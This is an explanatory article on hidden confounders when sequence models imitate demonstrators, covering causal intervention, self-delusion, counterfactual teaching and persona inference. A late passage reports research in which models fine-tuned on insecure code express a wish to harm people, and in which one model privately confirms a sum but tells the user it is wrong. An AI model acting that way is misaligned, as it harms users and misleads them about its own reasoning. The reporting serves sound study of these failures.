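# Hidden confounders when sequence models imitate mixtures of agents

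## What a model learns from the records of many agents

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a skill from recordings of someone who already has it, such as a driver or the operator of a robot arm. The person or machine in the recording is called the demonstrator, and the trained program is called the imitator once it chooses actions itself. Large language models also learn by imitation, since they are first trained to predict text that other people wrote. The demonstrators usually knew things that the record leaves out, and they differed in aims and skill. A model can predict such records very well and still act badly when it takes a demonstrator's place. Researchers disagree about why this happens and how to fix it.

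### From predicting actions to taking them

The simplest method is behavioural cloning, which *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) traces back to 1964. A developer collects many situations, each paired with the action the demonstrator took, and fits a function that predicts the action from the situation. The situation may include everything earlier in the recording. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, models that output probabilities are usually trained to minimise the negative log-likelihood of the demonstrated actions, given the history and the task. The loss at each step is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the demonstrator's action. With natural logarithms, the loss is about 0.1 if the model gave that action a probability of 90%, and 2.3 if it gave 10%.

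Such a model only predicts. To get behaviour out of it, the developer samples an action from the predicted distribution, carries it out, adds the action and its visible result to the history, and runs the model again. This is called autoregressive sampling. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, write the rule as sampling from P(next action | past actions, past observations). AI assistants work the same way. Developers place a user's request in a written dialogue and let the model complete the assistant's turn, as Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe in *The Persona Selection Model*.

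The model uses the same formula to predict actions and to choose them. In training, the past actions in that formula came from a demonstrator who had reasons for them, but when the model acts, they come from its own random draws.

### An average over hidden causes

Suppose cameras record commuters crossing the same bridge on winter mornings. The bridge is icy on one morning in five, and the local radio warns of it. Drivers who have heard the warning slow down before the bridge nine times in ten, while on other mornings one driver in ten slows down. The cameras capture the road ahead and the dashboard, but not the radio broadcast or the ice, which is transparent.

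A predictor with only this footage should expect slowing with probability 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26, an average over icy and ice-free mornings weighted by how common each is. Once a driver slows down, the probability of ice rises by Bayes' rule from 20% to 0.18/0.26, or about 69%. If the same odds apply again a little further on, the probability of a second slowing is now 65%, and a driver who does slow again raises the probability of ice to 95%.

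Chedid (2026), in *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention*, writes out the general rule, which has two parts:

- new weight of a cause = old weight × the probability which that cause gave to the latest event, divided by the sum of these products over all causes
- prediction = the sum, over all causes, of current weight × what that cause predicts next

Each new weight then serves as the old weight at the following step.

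Training on raw footage moves a neural network toward this average, even though the network has no list of causes to weigh. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) gives the Bayesian account of such training, and *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) sets out the argument compactly. The model's expected log loss exceeds that of the true weighted average by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, which is never negative and is zero only when they coincide. The weighted average is therefore the best possible predictor for anyone who cannot see the causes, and lowering the expected loss brings the model closer to it. On the bridge, a model that ruled out ice and forecast slowing at 10% would have an average log loss of about 0.68 per morning, compared with 0.57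 for the forecast of 26%.

The network need not compute the sum explicitly, and its developer need not know what the hidden causes are, or that there are any. But the network must be able to represent the average, and training must reach it. Genewein and colleagues cite experiments in which recurrent networks and transformers met both conditions on small problems. They consider the Bayesian picture plausible but incomplete for the largest models, because data, capacity and optimisation all fall short of the ideal, and because users give these models inputs unlike those seen in training.

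### Ice, hurry and a brake light

The ice is an example of hidden context, a fact about the world that the demonstrator knew and the record omits. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) gives a real example. Developers would like to train driving systems on footage of motorway traffic that drones film from above, but human drivers also react to the tail light of the car in front, which the footage doesn't show.

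Some of the commuters are late for work, so they overtake just before the bridge and brake at the last moment. A good predictor will use the overtaking to predict speeding afterwards. The missing variable here is agent identity, meaning which demonstrator, with which goals and skill, produced the record. *Towards Balanced Behavior Cloning from Imbalanced Datasets* (2025) treats even one person's demonstrations as a combination of sub-policies that vary with the task, the obstacles and the person's skill. Text is more varied still. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argued that a language model can infer properties of the agent likely to have written a passage, and that these inferences shape what it generates next. Marks and colleagues similarly hold that, in pre-training, a model has to simulate the participants in a forum discussion, with their goals and dispositions,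 to continue it well.

Ice affects the road, but a driver's hurry does not. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes missing context from missing identity by the errors they cause. Missing context leads to mistakes about the past state of the environment, and missing identity to mistakes about what the agent will do in future. One action can be evidence about both. A driver who slows before the bridge may have heard the warning or may be timid, and the footage alone does not show which.

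The cameras do record the brake light on the dashboard, which De Haan and colleagues use as their leading illustration. The light comes on when the driver presses the pedal, and since braking lasts a few seconds, a lit light at one moment predicts braking at the next. A model can therefore achieve a low training error by braking only when the light is on. On the road, it fails to start braking when a pedestrian steps out, because the light is still off. In their illustration, a second model with the dashboard masked out drives well. Removing information helps here, whereas the ice problem calls for adding information, such as a thermometer reading.

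Researchers disagree about how to classify this last failure. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) treats the hazard on the road as a hidden cause of both the braking and the lamp. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, argue that every relevant variable was visible in the experiments of de Haan and colleagues. They attribute the failure to covariate shift, a difference between the inputs seen in training and those met in use. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes the whole family of such failures as a persistent problem in which each instance has so far needed its own fix.

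### Seeing an action and setting it

Causal graphs describe these cases precisely. Here the graph has three nodes: Z for ice, A for whether the car slows down, and Y for whether it skids. Arrows run from Z to A (through the radio), from Z to Y, and from A to Y. Z is a confounder, a variable that influences both the action and something else, so that the two are correlated beyond any effect of one on the other.

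Suppose that on icy mornings, cars skid in 10% of crossings if they have slowed down and 40% if they have not, and that no cars skid on dry mornings. Slowing down is clearly safer. But the recorded drivers who slowed down skidded more than six times as often as those who did not, because most of the drivers who slowed down were on ice.

| | Car slows | Car keeps its speed |
|---|---|---|
| Skids among recorded drivers, P(y \| a) | 6.9% | 1.1% |
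| Skids if someone sets the speed from outside, P(y \| do(a)) | 2% | 8% |

The first row comes from conditioning, which means updating on the action as something a demonstrator chose. The second comes from intervention, written do(a), which sets the action to a from outside, so that it carries no information about its usual causes. On the graph, this means erasing every arrow that points into A and leaving the rest alone. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference with an espresso machine. The reading on its gauge is good evidence of the pressure in the boiler, but breaking the gauge and forcing the needle to zero doesn't change the pressure.

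When the record includes the confounder, the second row can be worked out from observations alone, by the back-door adjustment formula:

P(y | do(a)) = Σ_z P(y | a, z) · P(z)

The formula groups the cases by the value of Z and averages how often the outcome followed action a in each group, weighting each group by its share of all cases. For slowing, this gives 0.1 × 0.2 + 0 × 0.8 = 2%. Ordinary conditioning uses the same groups but weights them by P(z | a), their share of the cases where a occurred. This change of weights accounts for the whole difference between the rows of the table.

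The formula's name comes from the condition for using it. According to *Methods in causal inference. Part 1*, the adjustment variables must not include any effect of the action, and they must block every path between action and outcome that has an arrow pointing into the action. The records must also include some drivers who kept their speed on ice, because otherwise there is no data for that group. If nobody recorded the ice, the formula cannot be used to adjust for it. Kaddour and colleagues stress that no amount of data will isolate an effect that is not identifiable from the available variables.

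Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, work through a medical case with the same reversal. Physicians give one treatment to the oldest fifth of their patients and another to everyone else. A learning program's data include the treatments and recoveries but not the ages. With one set of numbers in their model, the first treatment would cure 40% of all patients and the second 20%, but the recorded recovery rates are 0% and 25%, respectively.

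An imitator on the bridge is like someone who sets the action from outside. If a program with no radio samples "slow down", it has learned nothing about the ice, so its probability of ice should stay at 20%. A plain sequence predictor with the same action in its history will raise that probability to 69%. Ortega and colleagues call this mistake self-delusion in *Shaking the foundations*.

### Where the data come from

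Records can also mislead because of how cases enter them. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* defines selection bias as the bias that arises when both the exposure and the outcome affect who is in the sample. *Inferring Causal Relationships Between Risk Factors and Outcomes from Genome-Wide Association Study* gives the example of ear and throat infections, which may be unrelated in the general population. Among patients at an ear, nose and throat clinic, however, someone without an ear infection is more likely to have a throat infection, since something brought them to the clinic. Confounding comes from failing to adjust for a common cause, whereas selection bias comes from adjusting for a common effect, perhaps without noticing. A developer who keeps only the footage of drivers who arrived safely also risks selection bias.

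Methods also differ in what data they can collect after the demonstrations are recorded. Some use only the fixed demonstrations. Others collect on-policy data from the imitator's own behaviour, on the road or in a simulator, which show what follows from actions that no informed driver had chosen. Others query an expert, as in the widely used DAgger algorithm, where the demonstrator says what the right action would have been in a situation that the imitator has reached. A commuter in the passenger seat who has heard the radio can correct the imitator for slowing needlessly on a dry morning, and the correction conveys some of the missing context. Such corrections are hard to collect. Spencer and colleagues note that people must make quick control decisions without the usual feedback from the controls, and de Haan and colleagues add that nobody wants to put a human driver into the dangerous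 situations that a half-trained imitator gets into.

Four lines of thought build on these ideas. The first holds that a model's own actions must be treated as interventions, and the second that the agent's identity is itself a hidden variable. The third is a debate over whether copied actions reflect wrong causes or covariate shift. The fourth seeks to use causal knowledge to repair a fixed set of demonstrations. They differ on whether more demonstrations solve the problem, whether the learner must act for itself, whether current language models treat their own output as evidence, and whether simulated people can answer causal questions.

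## The view that a model's own actions must count as interventions

The idea that a machine should not treat its own choices as evidence predates large language models. Ortega and Braun (2009), in *A Bayesian Rule for Adaptive Control based on Causal Interventions*, asked how to build a controller for an unknown environment from existing specialists, one for each environment it might meet. The natural approach, a Bayesian average of the specialists, goes wrong once the controller starts to act, because the controller counts its own outputs as evidence about which environment it is in. In 2021, Ortega and colleagues applied the argument to transformers and other sequence models and proposed a training method that avoids this mistake.

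### Two boxes, a prize and a frog

Ortega and colleagues explain the problem with a game. One of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog, and both arrangements are equally likely. An expert who knows the arrangement always opens the box with the prize. Recordings of the expert show which box the expert opened and what was in it, but not the arrangement that the expert knew beforehand. The expert opens box 1 in half of the recordings and box 2 in the other half, and finds the prize every time.

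A model trained on these recordings predicts them as well as possible. Before the expert moves, it assigns each box a probability of 1/2. Once the expert opens box 1, it correctly predicts a prize with probability 1.

Now the model plays in the expert's place. It has no information about the arrangement, so it samples a box at random, say box 1. The choice goes into the history, and the model forecasts the outcome with the same formula as before. If θ is the number of the box with the prize, the forecast is

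P(prize | box 1) = Σ_θ P(prize | θ, box 1) · P(θ | box 1) = 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1

The model would have been just as certain after sampling box 2. The right answer is 1/2, which comes from the back-door formula, where each arrangement keeps its prior probability:

P(prize | do(box 1)) = Σ_θ P(prize | θ, box 1) · P(θ) = 1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2 = 1/2

The prior stays for the same reason as on the icy bridge: the model chose its action without knowing the hidden fact.

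After the box is open, the model can update on its contents as well. With a for the action and o for the outcome, the two ways of updating are

- conditioning: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)
- intervening: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a)

The sign ∝ means that one computes the right-hand side for every θ and divides each result by the total. The formulas differ only in the factor P(a | θ), the probability that the expert would have chosen a if θ were true. Suppose the model opens box 1 and finds the frog. Intervening gives a weight of 0 to "prize in box 1" and 1/2 to "prize in box 2", so the prize is certainly in box 2. Conditioning gives both a weight of 0, which leaves Bayes' rule undefined, because the model had assigned probability 0 to finding the frog in box 1 after opening it.

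Engineers in control theory and reinforcement learning, where programs learn from rewards, seldom run into this problem. Ortega and colleagues point out that the models in these fields assign no probability to the controller's own actions. An action only selects which distribution of outcomes applies, so the factor P(a | θ) never appears. It does appear when a developer trains one network to predict both the actions and the observations in a recorded interaction.

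### One failed pull

Real experts make mistakes and real outcomes are noisy. Ortega and colleagues model this with a five-armed bandit, a slot machine with five levers. The best arm, θ, pays out with probability 0.75, and each of the others pays out with probability 0.25. The expert knows which arm is best but pulls it with probability only 0.6, and pulls each of the others with probability 0.1. The imitator starts by assigning each arm a probability of 0.2 of being the best.

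Suppose the imitator pulls arm 3 and gets nothing.

| | Arm 3 is best | Each other arm is best |
|---|---|---|
| Conditioning: weight | 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.03 | 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.015 |
| Conditioning: new belief | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Intervening: weight | 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05 | 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15 |
| Intervening: new belief | 0.08 | 0.23 |

A failure is three times as likely on a bad arm as on the best one, so it should divide the odds that arm 3 is the best by three. But an expert is six times as likely to pull an arm if it is the best, so conditioning on the pull also multiplies those odds by six. Together, the pull and the failure double the odds of arm 3 against any other arm. Two more failures on arm 3 would raise the probability that it is the best to 1/2 and then to 2/3. If the pulls were treated as interventions, those failures would lower it to about 3% and then 1%.

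Ortega and colleagues print three runs of twenty pulls for each policy, with the best arm labelled 1.

| Run | Pulls of the best arm, out of 20 | Pulls of the best arm in the last 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Conditioning, run 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Conditioning, run 2 | 17 | 10 |
| Conditioning, run 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Intervening, run 1 | 14 | 9 |
| Intervening, run 2 | 8 | 8 |
| Intervening, run 3 | 12 | 8 |

The conditional policy pulled arm 3 nineteen times in its first run and arm 2 fourteen times in its third. This repetition is latching, and whether it eventually stops depends on how informative the outcomes are compared with the expert's choices. The interventional policy tried several arms in each run before it moved to the best one.

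The six runs only illustrate the effect, and they don't quite fit the stated numbers. An imitator certain that arm 3 was best would still copy the expert's mistakes and pull it only 60% of the time, so eighteen pulls of arm 3 in a row, as in the first run, should happen about once in ten thousand tries. Perhaps the simulated expert made fewer mistakes than the description says. The direction of the effect follows from the formulas, but the runs are a poor guide to its size.

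In an older, larger simulation, Ortega and Braun set up two possible environments, one producing 60% zeros and the other 60% ones, and a specialist for each that output its more common symbol 90% of the time. They simulated each way of combining the specialists 1,000 times. The interventional controller always converged on the right specialist, but the conditional one settled on the wrong specialist in some runs. The conditional controller counts its own outputs as evidence about which environment it is in. Each output has a likelihood ratio of nine to one, compared with three to two for an observation, so it takes six contrary observations to outweigh a single random output.

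### Why the action cannot simply be deleted

Even if a model's own actions carry no evidence, they must stay in its history, because later data may depend on them. *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting* (Ortega and Braun, 2008; journal version 2010) illustrates this with a statistician who collects a data point x₁, updates her model, and has the model simulate the next point, x₂. She would not update on x₂, since it came from her own model. But if the source she is studying receives x₂ and then produces an x₃ that depends on it, she needs x₂ to interpret x₃. She must therefore keep x₂ in the likelihood of the later data, p(x₃ | x₁, x₂, θ), and drop its own likelihood, p(x₂ | x₁, θ), which is what treating x₂ as an intervention does.

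Ortega and Braun (2013), in *Generalized Thompson sampling for sequential decision-making and causal inference*, turn the story into a recipe:

1. Write the probability you want in terms of the joint distribution of all the variables.
2. Break the joint distribution into causal factors, one for each variable given its causes.
3. Wherever an action appears as a cause of something else, treat it as an ordinary known value.
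4. Wherever an action appears as an effect, replace its probability with 1 for the value chosen and 0 for all others.

In the bandit, the last step sets P(a | θ) to 1 for every θ, so that term cancels. Ortega and Braun's intuition is that an agent can be surprised by what it observes but not by what it chose to do.

Intervening can reveal more than observing. In one example, a device has a green and a red light that tend to be on together because one drives the other. If someone merely sees both lights on, either light is still equally likely to be the cause. If they switch the green light on themselves and the red light comes on, the probability that green drives red rises from 1/2 to 3/5. The increase comes from the red light's response, since the switching itself gives no information about which light drives the other.

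Ortega and Braun also offer a theorem about which controller behaves, on average, most like the specialist made for the true environment, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. The answer is the ordinary Bayesian mixture for a passive observer, but for a controller that acts it is a mixture whose weights change only when an observation arrives, which they call the Bayesian control rule. The theorem is weaker support than it may seem, because the quantity to be minimised already treats past actions as interventions. It shows that the rule is the unique best answer if one accepts that premise, which rests on the statistician's argument.

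Some work on sequence models now routinely assumes this premise. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) assumes that a policy's actions do not update the model's beliefs about the hidden parameter, and its proofs use this to break a long forecast into a product of one-step forecasts.

### Thompson sampling

Over many steps, the interventional policy draws its next action from

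P(next action | do(past actions), past observations) = Σ_θ P(next action | θ, history) · P(θ | do(past actions), past observations)

A program can sample from this sum without computing it. It draws one value of θ from its current probability distribution over θ, then does what the expert would do if that value were true. When the expert's policy is optimal for each θ, this is Thompson sampling (*A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*, 2017). William Thompson proposed the idea in 1933 for drug trials. If the evidence so far gives a 70% chance that drug A is better than drug B, doctors give A to 70% of the next patients and B to the rest, so that poor early results can't permanently rule out the better drug.

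The conditional policy also amounts to drawing a hypothesis and acting on it. After the failed pull in the bandit, it draws "arm 3 is best" 33% of the time, compared with 8% for the interventional policy. Under the conditional policy, every random draw makes the same draw more likely at the next step, whereas under the interventional policy only outcomes can make a draw more likely, so its randomness works as exploration.

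Ortega and Braun prove that their rule converges on the right specialist's policy if the number of specialists is finite and two conditions hold. The first is a stability condition, which roughly ensures that the controller can recover from its early mistakes. The second applies to environments that look the same as the true one as long as the controller follows the right policy. Their specialists must end up acting like the right specialist, because the controller might never find out which environment it is in.

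The Bayesian control rule can converge very slowly. Ortega and Braun give an example in which a reward comes only after k presses in a row of the correct button, which is A in one environment and B in another. One wrong press sends the player back to the start. A planner can find the correct button by trying one of them k times. The Bayesian control rule draws a new hypothesis at every step, so it mixes the buttons at random and needs about 2ᵏ presses, or about a million for k = 20. Keeping each hypothesis for several steps would help here, but Ortega and Braun note that this can fail in environments that change over time.

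The rule did well on easier problems. In the simulations with ten-armed bandits, it earned less at the start but eventually performed as well as Gittins indices, a standard method for computing optimal play. The indices took several hours to compute in advance, while the rule needed no preparation. A strategy that pulled the best-looking lever, with occasional random tries, stalled at choosing the best lever only 60% of the time. These comparisons support Thompson sampling as a way of acting under uncertainty, but they don't test intervening against conditioning, because none of the rival methods conditions on its own actions.

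### Sampling one action, scoring another

All this assumes that the designer can write down θ and the expert's policy for each value of it. A neural network trained on behaviour offers no such formula to edit. Ortega and colleagues therefore change the training, so that the network learns the interventional probabilities directly. They call the method counterfactual teaching. It needs an expert on hand and a supply of tasks, and each training episode runs as follows:

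1. A program draws a value of θ and shows it to the expert but not to the model.
2. The model gives a probability for each action the expert might take next, and samples its own action from those probabilities.
3. The expert, who can see everything that has happened so far, names the action they would take. The model's loss is −log of the probability it gave to that action.
4. The program throws the expert's action away. The model's own action goes into the history and into the environment.
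5. The environment responds to the model's action. The model has forecast this response too, and its loss is −log of the probability it gave to what happened. The response joins the history, and the next round starts at step 2.

The teaching is "counterfactual" because the model's loss depends on an action that nobody carried out and includes no penalty for the action the model sampled and took. The training algorithm must also treat that sampled action as a fixed input and not pass gradients back through it.

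The bandit shows why this works. In training episodes where the model began by pulling arm 3 and got no reward, arm 3 is the best arm only about 8% of the time, because the model chose without knowing θ. The expert will therefore name arm 3 as the next action in about 14% of these episodes, and a model that minimises its loss will learn that probability. In recordings of the expert, who knows θ, arm 3 is the best arm in a third of the episodes that begin the same way, and the expert pulls it again in 27% of them. A model trained on the recordings learns 27%, which is correct for predicting the expert but wrong after the model's own pull. Ortega and colleagues prove the general result that, if the network is flexible enough and training reaches the minimum, its outputs equal the interventional probabilities for both actions and observations.

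Two later papers reached a similar method from a different direction. *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2023) trained a transformer to predict the optimal action from a record of earlier interactions with an unfamiliar task, and found that this can implement posterior sampling, a generalisation of Thompson sampling. *Transformers as Decision Makers* (2023) gives a proof, and adds that the policy that produced the record need not be good, though a good one can reduce the number of samples required. This fits the causal account, which requires that whoever chose the recorded actions didn't know the answer, a condition that rules out an informed expert but not a clumsy policy.

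Another solution is to have the model predict outcomes but not actions. In *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (2024), a sequence model fills in unobserved outcomes, and the program then picks the action that looks best in the completed data. The paper's guarantee holds for histories gathered by any adaptive policy. This approach avoids misinterpreting an expert's choices because it does not model them, but it needs a measure of how good an outcome is, which imitation was supposed to make unnecessary.

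Counterfactual teaching, like DAgger, asks an expert about situations the learner has reached, but for a different reason. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) introduced DAgger in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* to stop errors from compounding. A learner that errs with probability ε in the situations an expert visits can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps, because one mistake leads to unfamiliar situations where it makes more. With an error rate of one in a thousand, it could make up to ten mistakes in 100 steps, compared with an average of 0.1 if errors did not compound. With DAgger, the number of mistakes grows roughly linearly with T, as long as the expert could recover quickly from the learner's mistakes.

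If unfamiliar situations were the only problem, a learner that predicted the expert perfectly would have little use for DAgger. In the two-box game, however, the model predicts the expert perfectly and still expects a prize in whichever box it opens. Ortega and colleagues say that with hidden context this bias remains no matter how expressive the model is or how much data it has. The reason for using DAgger also affects how one should collect the data. Ross and colleagues typically begin with the expert's own runs and later let the expert take the controls part of the time. This is harmless if unfamiliar situations are the only problem, but with hidden context it puts informed actions back into the training histories, and a model that reads those histories can again learn to treat its own actions as evidence.

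Esanu, in *Scrutinizing the foundations*, makes a related distinction between confounding and exposure bias in language models. Exposure bias is the mismatch between training on human text and continuing text the model wrote itself, and researchers often blame it for the drift of generated text. Esanu argues that training with human feedback reduces this mismatch but leaves the confounding in place.

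### Words from the user and words from the model

For a language model, the actions and the observations are both words. Ortega and colleagues consider an exchange of four words. A user supplies x₁, the model generates x₂, the user supplies x₃, and the model must predict x₄. Here θ stands for anything the human writers of the training text knew or felt but did not write down. An ordinary language model treats all three past words alike:

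- prediction: P(x₄ | x₁, x₂, x₃) = ∫ P(x₄ | θ, x₁, x₂, x₃) · P(θ | x₁, x₂, x₃) dθ
- belief: P(θ | x₁, x₂, x₃) ∝ P(x₃ | θ, x₁, x₂) · P(x₂ | θ, x₁) · P(x₁ | θ) · P(θ)

If the model generated x₂ itself, these should be

- prediction: P(x₄ | x₁, do(x₂), x₃) = ∫ P(x₄ | θ, x₁, x₂, x₃) · P(θ | x₁, do(x₂), x₃) dθ
- belief: P(θ | x₁, do(x₂), x₃) ∝ P(x₃ | θ, x₁, x₂) · P(x₁ | θ) · P(θ)

The factor P(x₂ | θ, x₁) is gone, as P(a | θ) was in the bandit. The word x₂ still appears as context for x₃ and x₄ because the user was replying to it. The two predictions for x₄ generally differ.

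Ortega and colleagues open their paper with an imagined conversation in which a fast-food assistant says that cheeseburgers are on the menu. The customer says that it's tacos, the assistant agrees, and when asked again it goes back to cheeseburgers. Made-up numbers show how the formulas could produce this. Suppose that cheeseburgers and tacos are equally likely at first, that staff in the training text name the right dish 95% of the time, and that a customer is ten times as likely to insist on tacos if the restaurant does serve them. The assistant picks "cheeseburgers" at random. If it conditions on its own answer, that answer favors cheeseburgers 19 to 1 and the correction favors tacos 10 to 1, so the probability of cheeseburgers is 66%. If it treats its answer as an intervention, only the correction counts as evidence, and the probability of tacos is 91%. The imagined conversation is not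 evidence that trained language models condition on their own outputs in this way, which would have to be tested by experiment.

To apply counterfactual teaching to dialogue, a developer would have to train the model on two versions of each word, one written by the user and one written by the model. With a vocabulary of two words, a history of three words then has 4³ = 64 forms instead of 2³ = 8. A network that sees one undivided stream of text cannot tell the versions apart. Ortega and colleagues also warn about an extreme case, in which a model's output ends up in the web text used in the next round of training. The model would then learn from its own guesses as if informed people had written them.

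Their analysis also covers a popular way of steering sequence models, which is to ask for an action that goes with a good final result. Suppose the recorded players could take a sure gain of 1 or bet on a fair coin to win or lose 10. Every player who gained 10 had bet, so a model conditioned on a gain of 10 will always bet, as if the coin were certain to land in its favor, even though the bet gains nothing on average. Ortega and colleagues count choosing a goal as an action too, so conditioning on it gives false information about θ.

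### Why recordings of experts fall short

Counterfactual teaching needs an expert who can answer questions during training. Most developers have only recordings, and Ortega and colleagues hold that in general these are not enough to train an imitator that acts correctly.

An attempt at counterfactual teaching with only recorded data can break down once the model acts. The developer picks a recording, lets the model predict the first action, and computes the loss from what the expert did. The model then samples its own action. If it differs from the expert's, the rest of the recording is unusable because it doesn't show what would have happened after the model's action. The developer might switch to another recording that starts with the model's action, but that one may come from a task with a different θ. In the two-box game, suppose the expert in the recording opens box 1 and the model opens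 box 2. Every recording that begins with box 2 goes on to show a prize, since experts open box 2 only when the prize is there. The spliced data would teach the model that whichever box it opens will hold a prize.

Ortega and colleagues stress that the problem would remain even if the data contained every possible sequence, because the confounder influenced the data as they were collected. In a different game, a host might wait for the player to choose a box and then slip the prize into it. The recordings would look the same as before, with each box opened half the time and the prize always in the opened box. But an imitator that picks at random would win every time in this game, and P(prize | do(box 1)) would be 1 instead of 1/2. Because the same recordings fit both games, no method can find the right probability from the recordings alone.

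Training therefore needs assumptions or information from outside the data. Ortega and colleagues suggested assumptions about the confounder, such as a list of hypotheses about what the expert might have known, but they had no general way to build these into training and called the problem open. Their claim is about the general case, so it does not rule out methods that exploit special structure in a task or obtain the missing information without an expert.

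### Where the difference is small

Ortega and colleagues do not expect self-delusion in every case. If the model can see θ before it acts, conditioning and intervening give the same forecasts, because the action adds no information about θ. In the icy bridge example, a thermometer that settled whether there was ice would be enough. Many observations implicitly identify θ. For instance, a camera image of a kitchen may show clearly which task a robot is supposed to perform.

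Informative outcomes shrink the difference too. If the best arm of the bandit paid out 99% of the time and the others 1%, then after a failed pull of arm 3, the probability that arm 3 is the best would be 1.5% under conditioning and 0.25% under intervention. The conditional estimate would still be six times too high, but this would rarely matter because both policies would almost certainly choose another arm. The policies behave differently when the observations are ambiguous and the model cannot gather more data to resolve its uncertainty. The imagined customer at least corrects the assistant, but a user who asks a question because they don't know the answer will usually send back nothing that could outweigh a wrong first guess.

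## The view that the agent's identity is itself a hidden variable

In the two-box game and the bandit, every recording came from the same kind of expert, and the hidden fact was about the world. In most text the author is also unknown, and Douglas and colleagues argue that this can confound a model much as missing context does. The remedy differs, because a model that treats all its actions as interventions avoids false inferences about the world but can lose track of which agent it is imitating.

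### Text by an unknown author

Andreas illustrates the idea with a toy encyclopedia in which each article has a single author. A third of the authors believe one set of statements, A, another third believe a different set, B, and the rest believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten statements each and trained a small recurrent network on them without author labels. Although the encyclopedia as a whole contradicts itself, each article the network generated was consistent with a single type of author. 31% fitted an A-author, 33% fitted a B-author, and 36% fitted only an author who believed both sets. A simple classifier applied to the network's internal state at the fifth token identified the type of author 98% of the time.

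The network starts an article with no author chosen in advance, and its first few statements, which are sampled at random, determine which author the rest of the article imitates. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe dialogue in the same way, with the model holding at each point a probability distribution over the characters who could have produced the conversation so far. They compare this to a game of twenty questions. A person answering the questions picks an object at the start and sticks to it, whereas a language model with no private notes only narrows the set of objects that would fit with each answer. If the guesser gives up, asks for the object, and then has the model regenerate its reply, the model will sometimes name a different object that fits all the earlier answers.

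Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, write this as a formula, where z stands for the speaker's unstated emotions, beliefs and goals:

P(reply | dialogue) = ∫ P(reply | dialogue, z) · P(z | dialogue) dz

This is the same weighted average as in the icy bridge example, except that the hidden variable is the speaker instead of the ice. A model that has learned this average from human dialogue should, on average, assign about the same probability to human replies as to its own samples. Kang and colleagues tested this on five collections of dialogue, using seven open models before and after the training that turns them into assistants. The original models gave nearly equal average probabilities to both. The assistant versions gave very high probabilities to their own output and much lower ones to human text. Equal averages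 don't prove that a model has the right distribution, but the large gap in the assistant versions shows that they no longer have it. Kang and colleagues attribute the gap to assistant training, which they say fixes the personality part of z so that it hardly depends on the dialogue any more.

Marks and colleagues, at Anthropic, propose a similar account of assistants. In their view, later training selects and refines one of the characters that the model learned in pre-training, and each training example is evidence about who that character is. They use this to explain why models trained on examples whose only bad behaviour is insecure code begin to express a wish to harm people. Someone who slips security holes into a program unasked is more likely to be malicious in general. If the prompts in the training examples ask for insecure code, the effect disappears, because the request already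 explains the code. They also cite work on OpenAI's GPT-4o, in which the internal feature that most strongly controlled this misbehaviour was also active on quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text.

Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete the account is. In one of their examples, Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed in its private reasoning that 3 + 5 = 8, told the user that this was incorrect, and then reversed itself. Few human authors write like that, and Marks and colleagues suggest that the model was trying and failing to combine contradictory beliefs about its character. That may be true, but an account is hard to refute if it can explain even a breakdown in character as the model playing a character badly.

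It can be difficult to work out which agent produced a record. In *Implicit Neural Representations of Individual Behavior*, Kang and Narasimhan (2026) trained networks on unlabelled episodes from robots, chess players and Formula One drivers, then tested whether the agent could be identified from the networks' internal codes. They warn that a network may recognise an agent by the situations it tends to be in rather than by how it responds to them. Their own method seeks the code that best explains how an agent's actions depend on its situation. It identified the agent perfectly in their larger tests with a simulated hopping robot, but its accuracy was low for the racing drivers, even though it ranked first there. When the agent's identity remains uncertain, a predictor must still average over several possible agents.

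### A good opening that bad players spoil

Douglas and colleagues show how this average can mislead a model that is supposed to win. In their example game, the player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win. A player who starts with a heart wins half the time, whatever they choose later. A player who starts with a diamond and then chooses any heart loses.

The best opening is clearly a diamond. But suppose that all the recorded players chose at random. Those who opened with a diamond won only a quarter of their games, because they needed two more diamonds, while those who opened with a heart won half. By Bayes' rule,

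P(diamond first | win) = (1/2 × 1/4) / (1/2 × 1/4 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 1/3

A developer can train a model on these games with the result written at the start of each record, then set the result to "win" and let the model play. The model will open with a heart two times in three. But if it opened with a diamond, it would always win, because every winning game that starts with a diamond continues with diamonds and the model would copy them. The model predicts that a diamond leads to a win a quarter of the time, which is correct for the random players but not for the model itself. Douglas and colleagues call this mismatch predictor-policy incoherence.

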